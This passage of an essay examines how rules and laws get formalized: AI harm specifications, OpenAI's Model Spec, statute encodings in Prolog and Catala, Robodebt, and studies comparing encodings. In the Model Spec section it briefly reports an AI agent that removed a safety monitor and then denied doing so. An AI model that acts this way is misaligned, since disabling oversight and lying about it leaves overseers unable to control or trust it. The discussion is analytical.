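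This reply seems right, and it affects which formalizations count as faithful, because a faithful formalization has to match the proper reading of its source text. A program that bans the memorial is faithful if the proper reading follows the text's plain meaning, but not if it follows the text's purpose. Somebody has to choose between these ways of reading before anyone can test whether the program is faithful.

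The toy car and the truck also need different safeguards. A programmer can let "vehicle" take a third value, "unsettled", and send those cases to a person. This handles the toy car if the programmer has defined the doubtful cases sensibly. It doesn't catch the truck, which has wheels and an engine, so the program classifies it as a vehicle rather than as unsettled. A defeasible rule could exempt memorials, but only if somebody had already thought of them.

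### An attempt at a proof

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to turn doubts like these into a theorem about information. Some of the informal arguments leading up to it resemble Waismann's. In one, a robot follows all its rules but still causes psychological harm, because the people who listed the harms left that kind out. The theorem is meant to show that every specification of harm has a gap like this.

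Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let S be the specification's classification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about O before we look at the specification. If p is the share of cases that are harmful, then

H(O) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when half the cases are harmful. The mutual information I(O; S) is the amount of this uncertainty that the specification removes:

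I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

Here H(O | S) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification's verdicts. Young's theorem is that I(O; S) is strictly less than H(O) whenever harm is "external" to the specification, so that some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch is short:

1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would require I(O; S) = H(O), which would mean that the specification fully determines O. This contradicts line 1.

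The argument depends on what "external" means. If it means that someone or something other than the specification determines what is harmful, line 1 doesn't follow. Suppose a panel of doctors classifies cases, half of them as harmful, and the specification copies the panel's answers. Once we know the specification's verdict on a case, we know the panel's, so H(O | S) = 0 and I(O; S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which equals H(O). The specification captures all the information in the panel's verdicts, even though the panel decided what counts as harm. Hospitals do something similar when they load their pharmacists' list of forbidden drug combinations into a prescribing program.

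Alternatively, "external" might mean that O contains information the specification lacks. The theorem is then true, but it only restates its assumption, and we would still need a reason to think that harm is external in this sense. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain all the information about a territory. But a specification of harm only has to classify each case correctly as harmful or not, which doesn't require reproducing everything about the case.

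Young also argues that the framework is testable. In an invented example, people label 1,000 medical triage scenarios, their disagreement gives H(O) = 0.8 bits, and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits. This result would show only that one system falls short, not that every system must. The inequality Young proposes to test is also weaker, with "at most" in place of "less than". It holds for any two variables, so no measurement could refute it. Entropy doesn't measure disagreement either, since H(O) would also be about 0.8 bits if everyone labeled the same quarter of the scenarios harmful.

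A worse problem is that the proposed measure of safety, I(O; S) divided by H(O), can give its highest possible score, 1, to a specification that is always wrong. Young says that a higher ratio means a better aligned system. But if a specification labels every harmful case "safe" and every safe case "harmful", anyone who knows its verdict can work out the truth by reversing it, so the ratio is 1.

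Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions that others could challenge. One is that O exists, meaning that every possible case already has a correct classification. Waismann's argument gives us reason to doubt this. In another of Young's examples, a triage system that has to minimize harm can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. People can agree about every medical fact and still disagree about which choice does less harm. If the word "harm" doesn't settle the matter, there was no right answer for the specification to capture until somebody decided. This is a real limit on specifying harm, but adding up bits won't reveal it because it isn't a shortage of information.

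### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, relies on philosophical argument instead of a theorem. On this account, anyone who tries to specify human values completely falls into a "specification trap", which combines three old problems:

- **The is-ought gap.** No amount of data about what people do or prefer implies what an AI system ought to do.
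- **Value pluralism.** People value things such as liberty and equality that have no common scale, so no formula for trading them off is correct for everyone.
- **The extended frame problem.** Any fixed encoding of values will go out of date as society changes, partly because AI changes it.

The is-ought gap is a fair objection to inferring values from behaviour, as developers do when they ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train a reward model to predict the answers. The gap is much less of a problem for the hospital, because someone who formalizes "the assistant must not disclose a record without consent" starts with an "ought" that the hospital has already issued and only has to preserve it.

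Pluralism, similarly, is mostly a problem for people who want a complete ranking of outcomes. The hospital can ban disclosing records without taking a position on liberty and equality. It does have to rank privacy against safety in emergencies, but it can add such priorities one conflict at a time and change them if they turn out badly.

The frame problem does affect the hospital, and it is close to open texture. Spizzirri expects AI systems to create new moral categories, such as "manipulated consent". Suppose the hospital wrote its consent rule when patients signed paper forms at a desk. A chatbot now asks for consent in the middle of a long, friendly conversation, and nearly everybody says yes. The log records the input predicate "consent" as true each time, and a monitor reports no breaches. When the hospital wrote the rule, it did not have to decide whether patients like these have really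 consented.

Spizzirri's conclusion is milder than the word "trap" suggests. In the original version, Spizzirri allowed that partial specifications can work if people keep revising them. In a 2026 revision, Spizzirri blames "closure", meaning that neither the system's objective nor the concepts it uses to interpret that objective can change in response to what the system does. Regular retraining does not fix this, in Spizzirri's view, because it replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". But Spizzirri finds closed specifications inadequate only for autonomous AI systems, and accepts them for systems that people use as tools.

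Spizzirri wants autonomous systems to have an "open" specification that keeps changing as the system deals with people. This would make proofs very hard to use, because a checker needs a fixed statement to check. If the meaning of "consent" can shift during a conversation, an earlier proof may concern a rule that no longer applies. Spizzirri agrees that verifying an open specification would be at least as hard as verifying a closed one, and sees force in the objection that the idea is so far only a placeholder for a solution.

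Courts manage with a less radical approach. A statute's text stays the same until parliament amends it, and a judge with recognised authority decides the cases it leaves open. A hospital could likewise keep its formulas fixed and have a nurse decide the open cases. It would still need a way to detect those cases, which the consent log in the example does not provide.

### Forbidding more than necessary

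Guaranteed safe AI, the plan to prove AI systems safe relative to a world model, seems to need a definition of harm. Its critics think this makes the plan unworkable for the most important threats. One proposed application is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't produce anything dangerous. The critics say that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

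Critics also point to what engineers have proved. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to prove that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. This was useful, but it did not guarantee a successful landing, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian weather.

Defenders reply that a specification doesn't have to match harm exactly, as long as it errs on the side of caution. To show that a virus can't infect anyone, they propose checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. The machine may make the DNA only if no pair could let the virus into a cell. This requires modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but the defenders accept this.

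A faithful specification of harm would have to forbid exactly the harmful acts, but a cautious one only has to forbid a larger set that contains them all, so whoever writes it needn't know where in that set the boundary of harm lies. Open texture therefore doesn't make every specification worthless. For example, the hospital could forbid its assistant to send any record outside the building without a nurse's approval. This rule covers every wrongful transfer of a record to an outsider without requiring a definition of "emergency".

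The approach still relies on some knowledge of harm, because somebody has to establish that the forbidden set contains all the harmful acts. The test for viruses shows how this can fail. As the critics note, a DNA sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a human cell with a gene-editing tool, and a test for whether a virus can enter cells on its own would not detect that. A correct proof that a virus can't infect anyone would therefore not establish that its DNA can't hurt anyone.

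Caution also requires a safe alternative. A DNA machine that refuses an order does little damage, but when the hospital's assistant refused to send the list of medicines abroad, the patient died. If acting and refusing can both cause harm, forbidding every potentially harmful option leaves the assistant with nothing it can do. Some proposals deal with this by pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup. The proof then shows only that the system stays in states from which the backup can bring it to safety. This suits a power grid with a known safe mode, but the assistant would need an equivalent, such as a nurse who always answers the phone.

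Critics and defenders agree that formal safety specifications don't suit chatbots. The critics observe that a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context, so a checker can't tell from a chatbot's reply alone whether it will misinform anyone. The defenders consider natural language too open a domain for such specifications, and recommend their approach for things like electrical grids and supply chains. The two sides still disagree about how much valuable work belongs to areas like these. The defenders think that many narrow applications could add up to a lot, while the critics want to see a working demonstration.

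### Principles that the model interprets

Chatbot developers therefore rely on principles written in ordinary language, which they train the model to interpret. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means official. The Model Spec has no exact rules of meaning, so it isn't a formal specification.

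On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values for the model, which the text now calls GPT: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. This definition includes no default utility, default action or causal model, so GPT has to work out for itself what to compare with what.

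In the document, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers give instructions within them, and users give instructions within the developers' limits. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults, which users and developers can change. Defeasible logic would represent this structure with a priority relation, but GPT has to judge whether two instructions conflict and whether a user's remark counts as changing a default.

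The reason for using such a text is essentially Hart's. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage of the Spec warning that a model that only follows instructions literally fails in the cases people did not fully anticipate, where its abilities would be most useful. The passage also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because that replaces the person's judgment with its own. So GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

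This is a compromise between Fuller and his critics. GPT should read instructions in light of their purpose and leave decisions to the people entitled to make them. When a request is unclear, it should ask or try to cover the possible meanings.

A text like this is much more flexible. A model that interprets the park rule by its purpose can allow the memorial without a written exception and can tell the dozing passenger from the man with the pillow. The new Spec also forbids GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An engineer who expressed that rule in temporal logic would have to define every indirect route as an event in the log, and would probably miss some.

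No one could prove the statement "GPT complies with the Model Spec", because no exact rule determines which runs comply. If a fixed grader, such as a second model, replaced the Spec's text, someone might prove that the grader accepts every output of a small system. But as with any judge that screens outputs, the proof would show compliance only to the extent that the grader is accurate.

A program also cannot reliably determine whether two versions of a rulebook written in English differ in effect, so we can only compare opinions. The October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the Spec's highest level of authority, the root level, to the user level. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, and reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, assessed the move as making no functional difference, given what users could already do. If both versions were written in linear temporal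 logic, a program could search for a run that one accepts and the other rejects, and would either find one or prove that none exists.

The five values can also conflict, and Mowshowitz says they frequently do. A program can at least search a formal rulebook for contradictions before anybody relies on it. Spizzirri objects that listing principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, and that training then produces some weighting inside the network that even the designers can't read. Worked examples could show what weighting the authors want, and the Spec contains many. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. In Hart's terms, these examples come from the core, while the model needs help with cases in the penumbra.

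OpenAI is training its models to follow the Spec but admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin notes that a week before the new version came out, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. No interpretation of the five values would allow that. A formal specification to prevent the removal would have been easy to write, since "the agent's account can't delete or modify the monitor" is a property of access permissions, which engineers know how to state and check.

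The hospital could use both kinds of rule. Suppose it tells its assistant in plain English to protect patients' privacy, but not to let anyone come to serious harm because a doctor can't see a record. When the woman calls about her brother, a capable model can understand the instruction's purpose, look up the foreign clinic's number and offer to call it back. A fraudster with a sad story could exploit the same latitude. The hospital can test the assistant on a thousand invented callers and measure how often it is fooled, but the next caller may try something new. If the software releases a record only after a nurse enters a code, engineers can prove that it never releases one without the code, however persuasive the caller is, though the nurse still has to decide whether the call is an emergency.

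## Statutes written as programs

People who formalize a statute have to take the text as the legislature left it, whereas a hospital can rewrite a rule that is hard to formalize. Statute projects are therefore a better test of how much real law fits into an exact language. They also show which questions the encoders had to answer for themselves.

### British nationality in Prolog

In the summer of 1983, a student called Fariba Sadri spent two months translating the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot et al., 1986) reports that she covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without expert legal help and wrote about 500 rules. The team picked this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and no court had yet interpreted it, which made it easier to translate than most statutes.

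The rules are in an extended form of Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of statements like "A if B and C". To prove A, the program tries to prove B and then C, and it asks the user about anything its rules don't settle. Section 1(1) of the Act, on people born in the UK, becomes roughly this:

Person x becomes a citizen on day d, under section 1(1), if

- x was born in the UK on day d,
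- the Act was in force on day d, and
- on day d, one of x's parents was a British citizen or was settled in the UK.

The first version of this rule mentioned neither the day nor the section under which x became a citizen. But section 1(3) gives a right to register to some people who are not citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record how and when each person had acquired citizenship. Later sections caused more trouble because, under the Act, a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, and a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. A child can therefore gain a legal father years after birth, so every rule that mentioned parents needed a date. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether such a change was easy.

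Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error. They compared the formalized Act to a set of mathematical axioms, from which one can derive theorems rigorously, though "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

The British Nationality Act 1981 contains vague phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The logic program written from the Act treats these as input predicates and gives conditional answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Some input predicates are precise but depend on other laws. To work out whether a baby born in May 1983 was British, the user must tell the program whether his father had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. A user who doesn't know would have to consult an expert or a second program.

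Official discretion turned out to be easy to encode. In special circumstances, the Secretary of State may read "twelve months" in one section as "six years". The program has one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to make this substitution. These rules are enough to determine who is a citizen, but not whether the Secretary of State should make the substitution.

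The team found less ambiguity than they had expected, and say they could usually identify the intended reading easily. This is weak evidence that the Act is clear, since people without legal training may not notice a second reading. They still had to settle some questions themselves. For example, the Act doesn't specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The program uses the day someone finds the baby, which is convenient because the date of birth may be unknown, but Sergot and colleagues concede that the text points to that date.

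### Unknown parents and dead citizens

Abandoned babies also caused a harder problem. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog has only one kind of "not", called negation as failure: "not P" holds if every attempt to prove P fails. This works well for most exceptions, but using it throughout section 1(2) has the following result:

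1. The baby is a citizen unless the program can show that it has no qualifying parent.
2. The program accepts that the baby has no qualifying parent if it can't prove that the baby has one.
3. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program can't prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
4. The program concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent, and refuses it citizenship.

The program would therefore deny citizenship to the babies the section is meant to protect. The team solved this by counting the contrary as shown only if both parents have been identified and neither was a citizen or settled in the UK. But to prove that a mother was not a citizen, the program would have to rule out every route to citizenship in the Act, and there were too many to spell out. So "was not a British citizen" became an input predicate that the user has to supply, even though the Act is mostly a definition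 of who is a citizen.

Formalizing the section also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents turn up later and neither of them qualified, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is British. The Act has no provision for this, so the drafters don't seem to have thought of it.

Other sections depend on what would have happened in different circumstances. One of them covers people who would have become citizens "but for" having died or renounced their citizenship. Taken literally, this raises the same problem as definitions of harm, since someone who hadn't died might, for example, have emigrated. Sergot and colleagues assumed that the phrase was only meant to avoid repeating a long list of conditions. They wrote one set of rules for people who were alive on the relevant date and another for people who had died before it but otherwise met the conditions. This was tedious but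 possible. They thought the main difficulty with such phrases was working out what the drafter meant, and that a better logic wouldn't help with that.

### A tax rule in Catala

The nationality program was an experiment that nobody intended to use in practice. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) has a more practical aim. It presents a programming language of the same name for tax and benefit law, where statutes often describe calculations in prose. The language's core is a form of default logic, so a general rule can come first and its exceptions later, as in most statutes. A programmer copies in a paragraph of the law and writes the code for it directly underneath, preferably working with a lawyer.

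Their main example is Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. Its central provisions are:

- **(a)** The profit is exempt if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale.
- **(b)(1)** At most $250,000 is exempt.
- **(b)(2)(A)** For a couple filing a joint tax return, the limit is $500,000 if either of them owned the home for long enough, both lived there for long enough, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years.

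The Catala version first lists the facts it needs, such as the periods when each person owned the home and lived in it. In simplified form, the rules are then:

- Definition: limit = $250,000.
- Exception, if the conditions in (b)(2)(A) hold: limit = $500,000.
- Definition: exempt profit = the smaller of the profit and the limit if the conditions in (a) hold, and otherwise $0.

A couple who meet all the conditions and make a profit of $600,000 pay tax on $100,000 of it. If only one of them lived in the home for long enough, the exception doesn't apply. The next paragraph of the statute sets the limit at the sum of what each spouse "would be entitled" to if they weren't married. This is another counterfactual, but the program can handle it by running the single-person calculation once for each spouse. The limit is $250,000 + $0, so the couple pay tax on $350,000.

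If the programmer forgets to mark the second limit as an exception, both limits apply to the first couple and the program stops with an error. Stopping is safer than silently choosing one limit, but the mistake stays hidden until someone runs a case where both apply.

Even this short passage leaves questions open. The code counts "2 years" as 730 days because a tax regulation defines a year as 365 days for this purpose. Two calendar years that include a leap day last 731 days, so an encoder who had read only the statute might have treated some sellers differently. The code also assumes that the two years of ownership and the two years of residence needn't overlap, which the statute implies but doesn't state. The law also doesn't specify how to round to whole cents, according to Communications of the ACM. The law professor Sarah Lawsky, who teaches Section 121 every year, spent hours debating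 a fine point of it with Protzenko.

In four two-hour sessions, the team formalized about 15% of the section in around 350 lines, including the text of the law. They think a small group could formalize the entire Internal Revenue Code in a few years.

The team has finished formalizing a smaller body of law, the 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders that govern French family benefits. The formalization takes about 1,500 lines, again including the legal text. It gave the same results as the government's online simulator on the team's test cases. The team then read the simulator's source code, which is part of the OpenFisca project, and found that it applied the income cap on family benefits to families with one child in France's overseas territories, even though the cap doesn't apply to them. The OpenFisca developers corrected the error after learning of it. The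 test cases had missed it because none involved a family affected by the error.

### What the Catala proof covers

A computer can't run Catala directly, so a compiler translates it into an ordinary programming language. Merigoux and colleagues proved part of this translation correct. In Catala's core language, every value has a default definition and a list of exceptions, and the computer evaluates them as follows:

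- If two or more exceptions apply, it stops and reports a conflict.
- If exactly one applies, it uses the value from that exception.
- If none applies, it uses the default, provided that the default's own condition holds.

Ordinary programming languages have nothing like this, so the compiler produces code that tries each exception in turn and tracks whether one has already applied. Using the proof assistant F\*, the team proved that whenever the original calculation produces a value, the translated one produces the same value. The proof took a month and about 3,500 lines, for a compiler step of only about 100 lines. It was worth the effort because the team discovered that the standard form of the theorem was false for their translation, and they had to prove a different one.

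The proof covers a simplified version of the language. The real compiler is a separate program of about 13,000 lines, and the team compared the compiler's version of this step with the proved one by eye. More importantly, the proof starts from the Catala code and doesn't check whether that code matches the statute. If a programmer mistyped the limit in Section 121 as $25,000, the compiled program would use the wrong limit and the proof would still hold.

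Lawyers are supposed to catch mistakes like that, and the team tested how well they might do it. They gave 18 French law students with no programming experience part of the code for Section 121, with an inequality sign deliberately reversed. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The team found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students were reading foreign tax law, but five of them were still willing to vouch for incorrect code.

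Existing practice may be no better. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed staff at a large French agency, where lawyers turn the statutes into a detailed specification in French and programmers write code from it, often without looking at the statutes. The programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the specification meant. Lawsky points out that commercial tax software in the United States encodes the government's tax forms, not the tax code, so the officials who design the forms make most of the hard judgements before a programmer sees anything.

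According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, the French tax authority calculates income tax using a language and compiler that it designed in 1990 and now finds increasingly hard to maintain. By March 2026, the Catala team had carried out one proof of concept with this authority and another with the national family benefits fund, as reported in Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). These trials don't yet show that an authority can rely on Catala for everybody's taxes or benefits.

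### Data protection and safe distances

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contains far fewer numbers than tax law. The DAPRECO project formalized it in a version of input/output logic, and Livio Robaldo and colleagues published the result in 2020. Of its 966 rules, 271 are obligations and 76 are permissions. The other 619, nearly two thirds of the total, are definitional rules that connect the regulation's terms by stating what counts as what.

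Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation that learns of a data breach must notify the authorities "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" afterwards, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A program can represent the duty, the deadline and the exception, and a clock can measure the time. But somebody still has to decide whether meeting the deadline was feasible, whether a delay was undue and whether a risk was unlikely.

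Traffic law is different again, because a self-driving car can't stop to ask a lawyer. Under German law, drivers must as a rule keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. In temporal logic, this looks simple:

always ( a vehicle is ahead in the same lane → gap ≥ d )

Now someone has to define the safe distance d. Let v be the speed of the car behind, r its reaction time and a its maximum braking, and let u and b be the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle in front. Before it brakes, the car behind travels vr. It then needs v²/2a to stop, while the vehicle in front needs u²/2b. If the vehicle in front brakes at least as hard as the car behind can, and starts no faster, the gap is smallest once both have stopped. The safe distance is then:

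d = vr + v²/2a − u²/2b

The law supplies none of the values for r, a and b. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h:

| Reaction time | Braking, car behind | Braking, vehicle in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 41 m |

A car 35 metres behind another satisfies the first two versions of the rule and breaks the third. All three are reasonable ways to make the same sentence exact, at least if a computer is driving the car in the first row.

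The encoder has to interpret the words "as a rule" too. When another driver pulls into the gap, the car behind instantly breaks the formula without having done anything. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues, who formalized German motorway rules in 2020, therefore gave the car behind a short time to restore the distance. They used metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators like "always" and "eventually". The encoder also has to choose the length of that time limit.

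### What one team can't tell us

These projects show that large parts of real statutes can be encoded, but they don't show that a second team would have made the same choices. Another student might have dated the abandoned baby's citizenship from birth, and another engineer might have assumed stronger brakes.

The teams also chose texts that suited their methods. Sergot and colleagues wanted an Act without case law, and Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to law that leaves little room for judgement. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether a statute full of phrases like "reasonable care" could be written as a program.

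The closest thing to a comparison comes from French family benefits, which two teams had encoded separately. Their programs agreed on the test cases but disagreed about one-child families overseas. The text was clear on this point, and one team had missed it. When the text allows more than one reading, we couldn't tell from a disagreement which program to correct.

### Robodebt

These encoders were all trying to reproduce the law, but the Australian government built a welfare debt recovery system that calculated debts by a different rule from the one in the statute. The system, which became known as Robodebt, began with trials in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated what went wrong, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes.

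Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Tax office figures showed how much each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt compared these figures with the income the person had declared. If they differed and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

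Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13, truthfully declaring that she earns nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the system calculates that she earned $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight. To see the effect, take a simple invented benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200:

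| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Income according to Robodebt | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on that income | None claimed | $100 |

She was entitled to the 13 × $500 = $6,500 she received. On the averaged income she would have been entitled to only 13 × $100 = $1,300, so the system bills her for $5,200 that she doesn't owe. The real scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which here would be $520.

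The system went wrong by using a number that was easier to look up instead of the input the Act requires, "income in this fortnight". The division is correct, and the averaged incomes add up to the right total for the year. If the employer had reported the dates she worked, dividing by 13 would have given $2,000 a fortnight and no debt.

Cases like this were not rare. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford notes that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging affects students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that" when he raised the problem in 2017.

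The scheme also handled missing information differently. Previously, a mismatch with the tax data had only prompted an official to investigate. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and if the person couldn't explain the difference, they asked the employer for details. Robodebt was designed to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible, and it used the average if a person didn't respond. People had to disprove debts from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep their payslips for only six months. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the trials, so the officials in charge could have predicted that most debts would be based on unconfirmed averages.

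Robodebt also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. A formal specification of what the department wanted could have helped engineers find these faults. It would not have exposed the averaging, because the department wanted it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, and a briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Even a valid proof that the software did exactly what the department had specified would not have prevented the woman's $5,200 bill.

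A program based on the Act, with a separate income for each fortnight, would have given her a debt of zero, and anyone who ran both programs would have seen the difference. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. One of the Commission's 57 recommendations is that departments that automate decisions should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Those experts could then test a case like hers before the letters go out.

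## Experiments on whether formalizations agree

The two French benefit programs allowed one comparison between encodings of the same law. Researchers have also run experiments to make such comparisons, first with people and later with language models.

### Programmers and a speed limit

Programmers can formalize the same law very differently, even a speed limit, which seems about as easy to program as any law because it only compares two numbers. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes how, in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues had 52 programmers each write software to issue speeding tickets from a sensor's record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit.

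The programmers all had the same data, but the law didn't tell them what to count. In *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers explain that the programmers had to choose whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or a run of consecutive readings was a single one. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second, and a driver goes slightly too fast for ten minutes, except for one second in the middle at exactly the limit. The software could reasonably issue:

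- 599 tickets, if every reading above the limit is an offence
- 2 tickets, if every unbroken stretch is an offence
- 1 ticket, if it ignores one-second gaps
- none, if it allows a small margin of error

A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and never has to answer this question.

One group of programmers received a specification that had passed legal review. Their results still varied, but less, because whoever wrote the specification had already made some of the choices.

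### Coders with legal training

These programmers had no legal training, so lawyers might do better. In a two-week experiment, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024, *Encoding legislation*) asked three legally trained people to encode the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. The coders first worked independently, then agreed on a common list of terms, such as names for the acts and conditions in the provisions, and wrote the rules independently again.

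Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, summarize how similar the results were:

| What was compared | Working alone | After agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | About 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | About 3% | 26–53% |

Even with a shared vocabulary, the coders wrote equivalent rules only about a quarter to a half of the time. Witt and colleagues found that checking the code for formal mistakes made the encodings more similar, but the coders still struggled to interpret the Act.

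These figures probably overstate how often the coders would have reached different verdicts. One coder can write a single rule where another writes three, and the two encodings may still treat every case the same way. But two encodings can also match almost word for word and give opposite verdicts because one has "and" where the other has "or". To find out whether a difference matters, we need to compare the formalizations' verdicts.

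### How a solver finds the disagreements

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, do this with a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. They explain the method with an invented rule. An organization may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if

- (a) the retention period has expired;
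- (b) the person has requested erasure.

The drafter has left out the word between (a) and (b). One formalization supplies "or", and the other supplies "and":

- A: keep = basis and not ( expired or requested )
- B: keep = basis and not ( expired and requested )

The solver then finds every kind of case on which A and B differ:

1. It looks for a combination of facts that gives different results. Suppose it finds one with a legal basis, an expired period and no request. A requires deletion, and B lets the organization keep the data.
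2. It removes any fact that makes no difference. All three matter here. If the formulas also mentioned whether the data was on paper, the solver would drop that.
3. It excludes all cases that fit this pattern and searches again. Now it finds a legal basis, an unexpired period and a request.
4. It excludes that pattern too and searches a third time. Nothing is left, so the two patterns cover every disagreement.

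If the first search finds nothing, the formalizations are equivalent. Otherwise, a language model turns selected patterns into short stories for a lawyer to judge. The first pattern becomes a story about a hospital that has kept a patient's records past the retention period, although the patient never asked the hospital to erase them.

Real formalizations rarely use the same terms, so Vernie and Grabmair first have a language model match their concepts. The solver then compares two formalizations using the most detailed concepts they share. If B also lists the ways a person can request erasure and A doesn't, the comparison treats "requested" as a single input and ignores the list. Two formalizations can therefore count as equivalent even if a request by phone is valid under only one of them.

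### Nine models and ten provisions

Vernie and Grabmair gave nine language models the text of ten provisions of EU law on subjects such as data protection, consumer contracts and AI. Each model wrote one formalization per provision, as a tree of conditions combined with "and", "or" and "not". The nine formalizations of each provision make 36 pairs, so there were 360 pairs across the ten provisions. In 56 of these, the two formalizations shared too few concepts for a useful comparison. Most of those pairs had counted as equivalent only because they had so few shared concepts on which they could differ.

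Of the other 304 pairs, roughly half were equivalent. The rest differed on between 1 and 58,283 patterns of facts. One misplaced "or" near the top of a tree can produce thousands of these differences, so the larger numbers are less serious than they look. The share of concepts that two formalizations had in common was barely correlated (0.09) with the number of patterns on which they differed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the other model in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 32%. A model that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right, so Qwen's lower rate doesn't show that it is better at the legal task.

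The models were given only the provision, without the definitions, official guidance or court decisions that a lawyer would look up. Some disagreements might disappear if the models had these, and new ones might appear if the comparison included the details it now leaves out.

### Real ambiguity or a mistake

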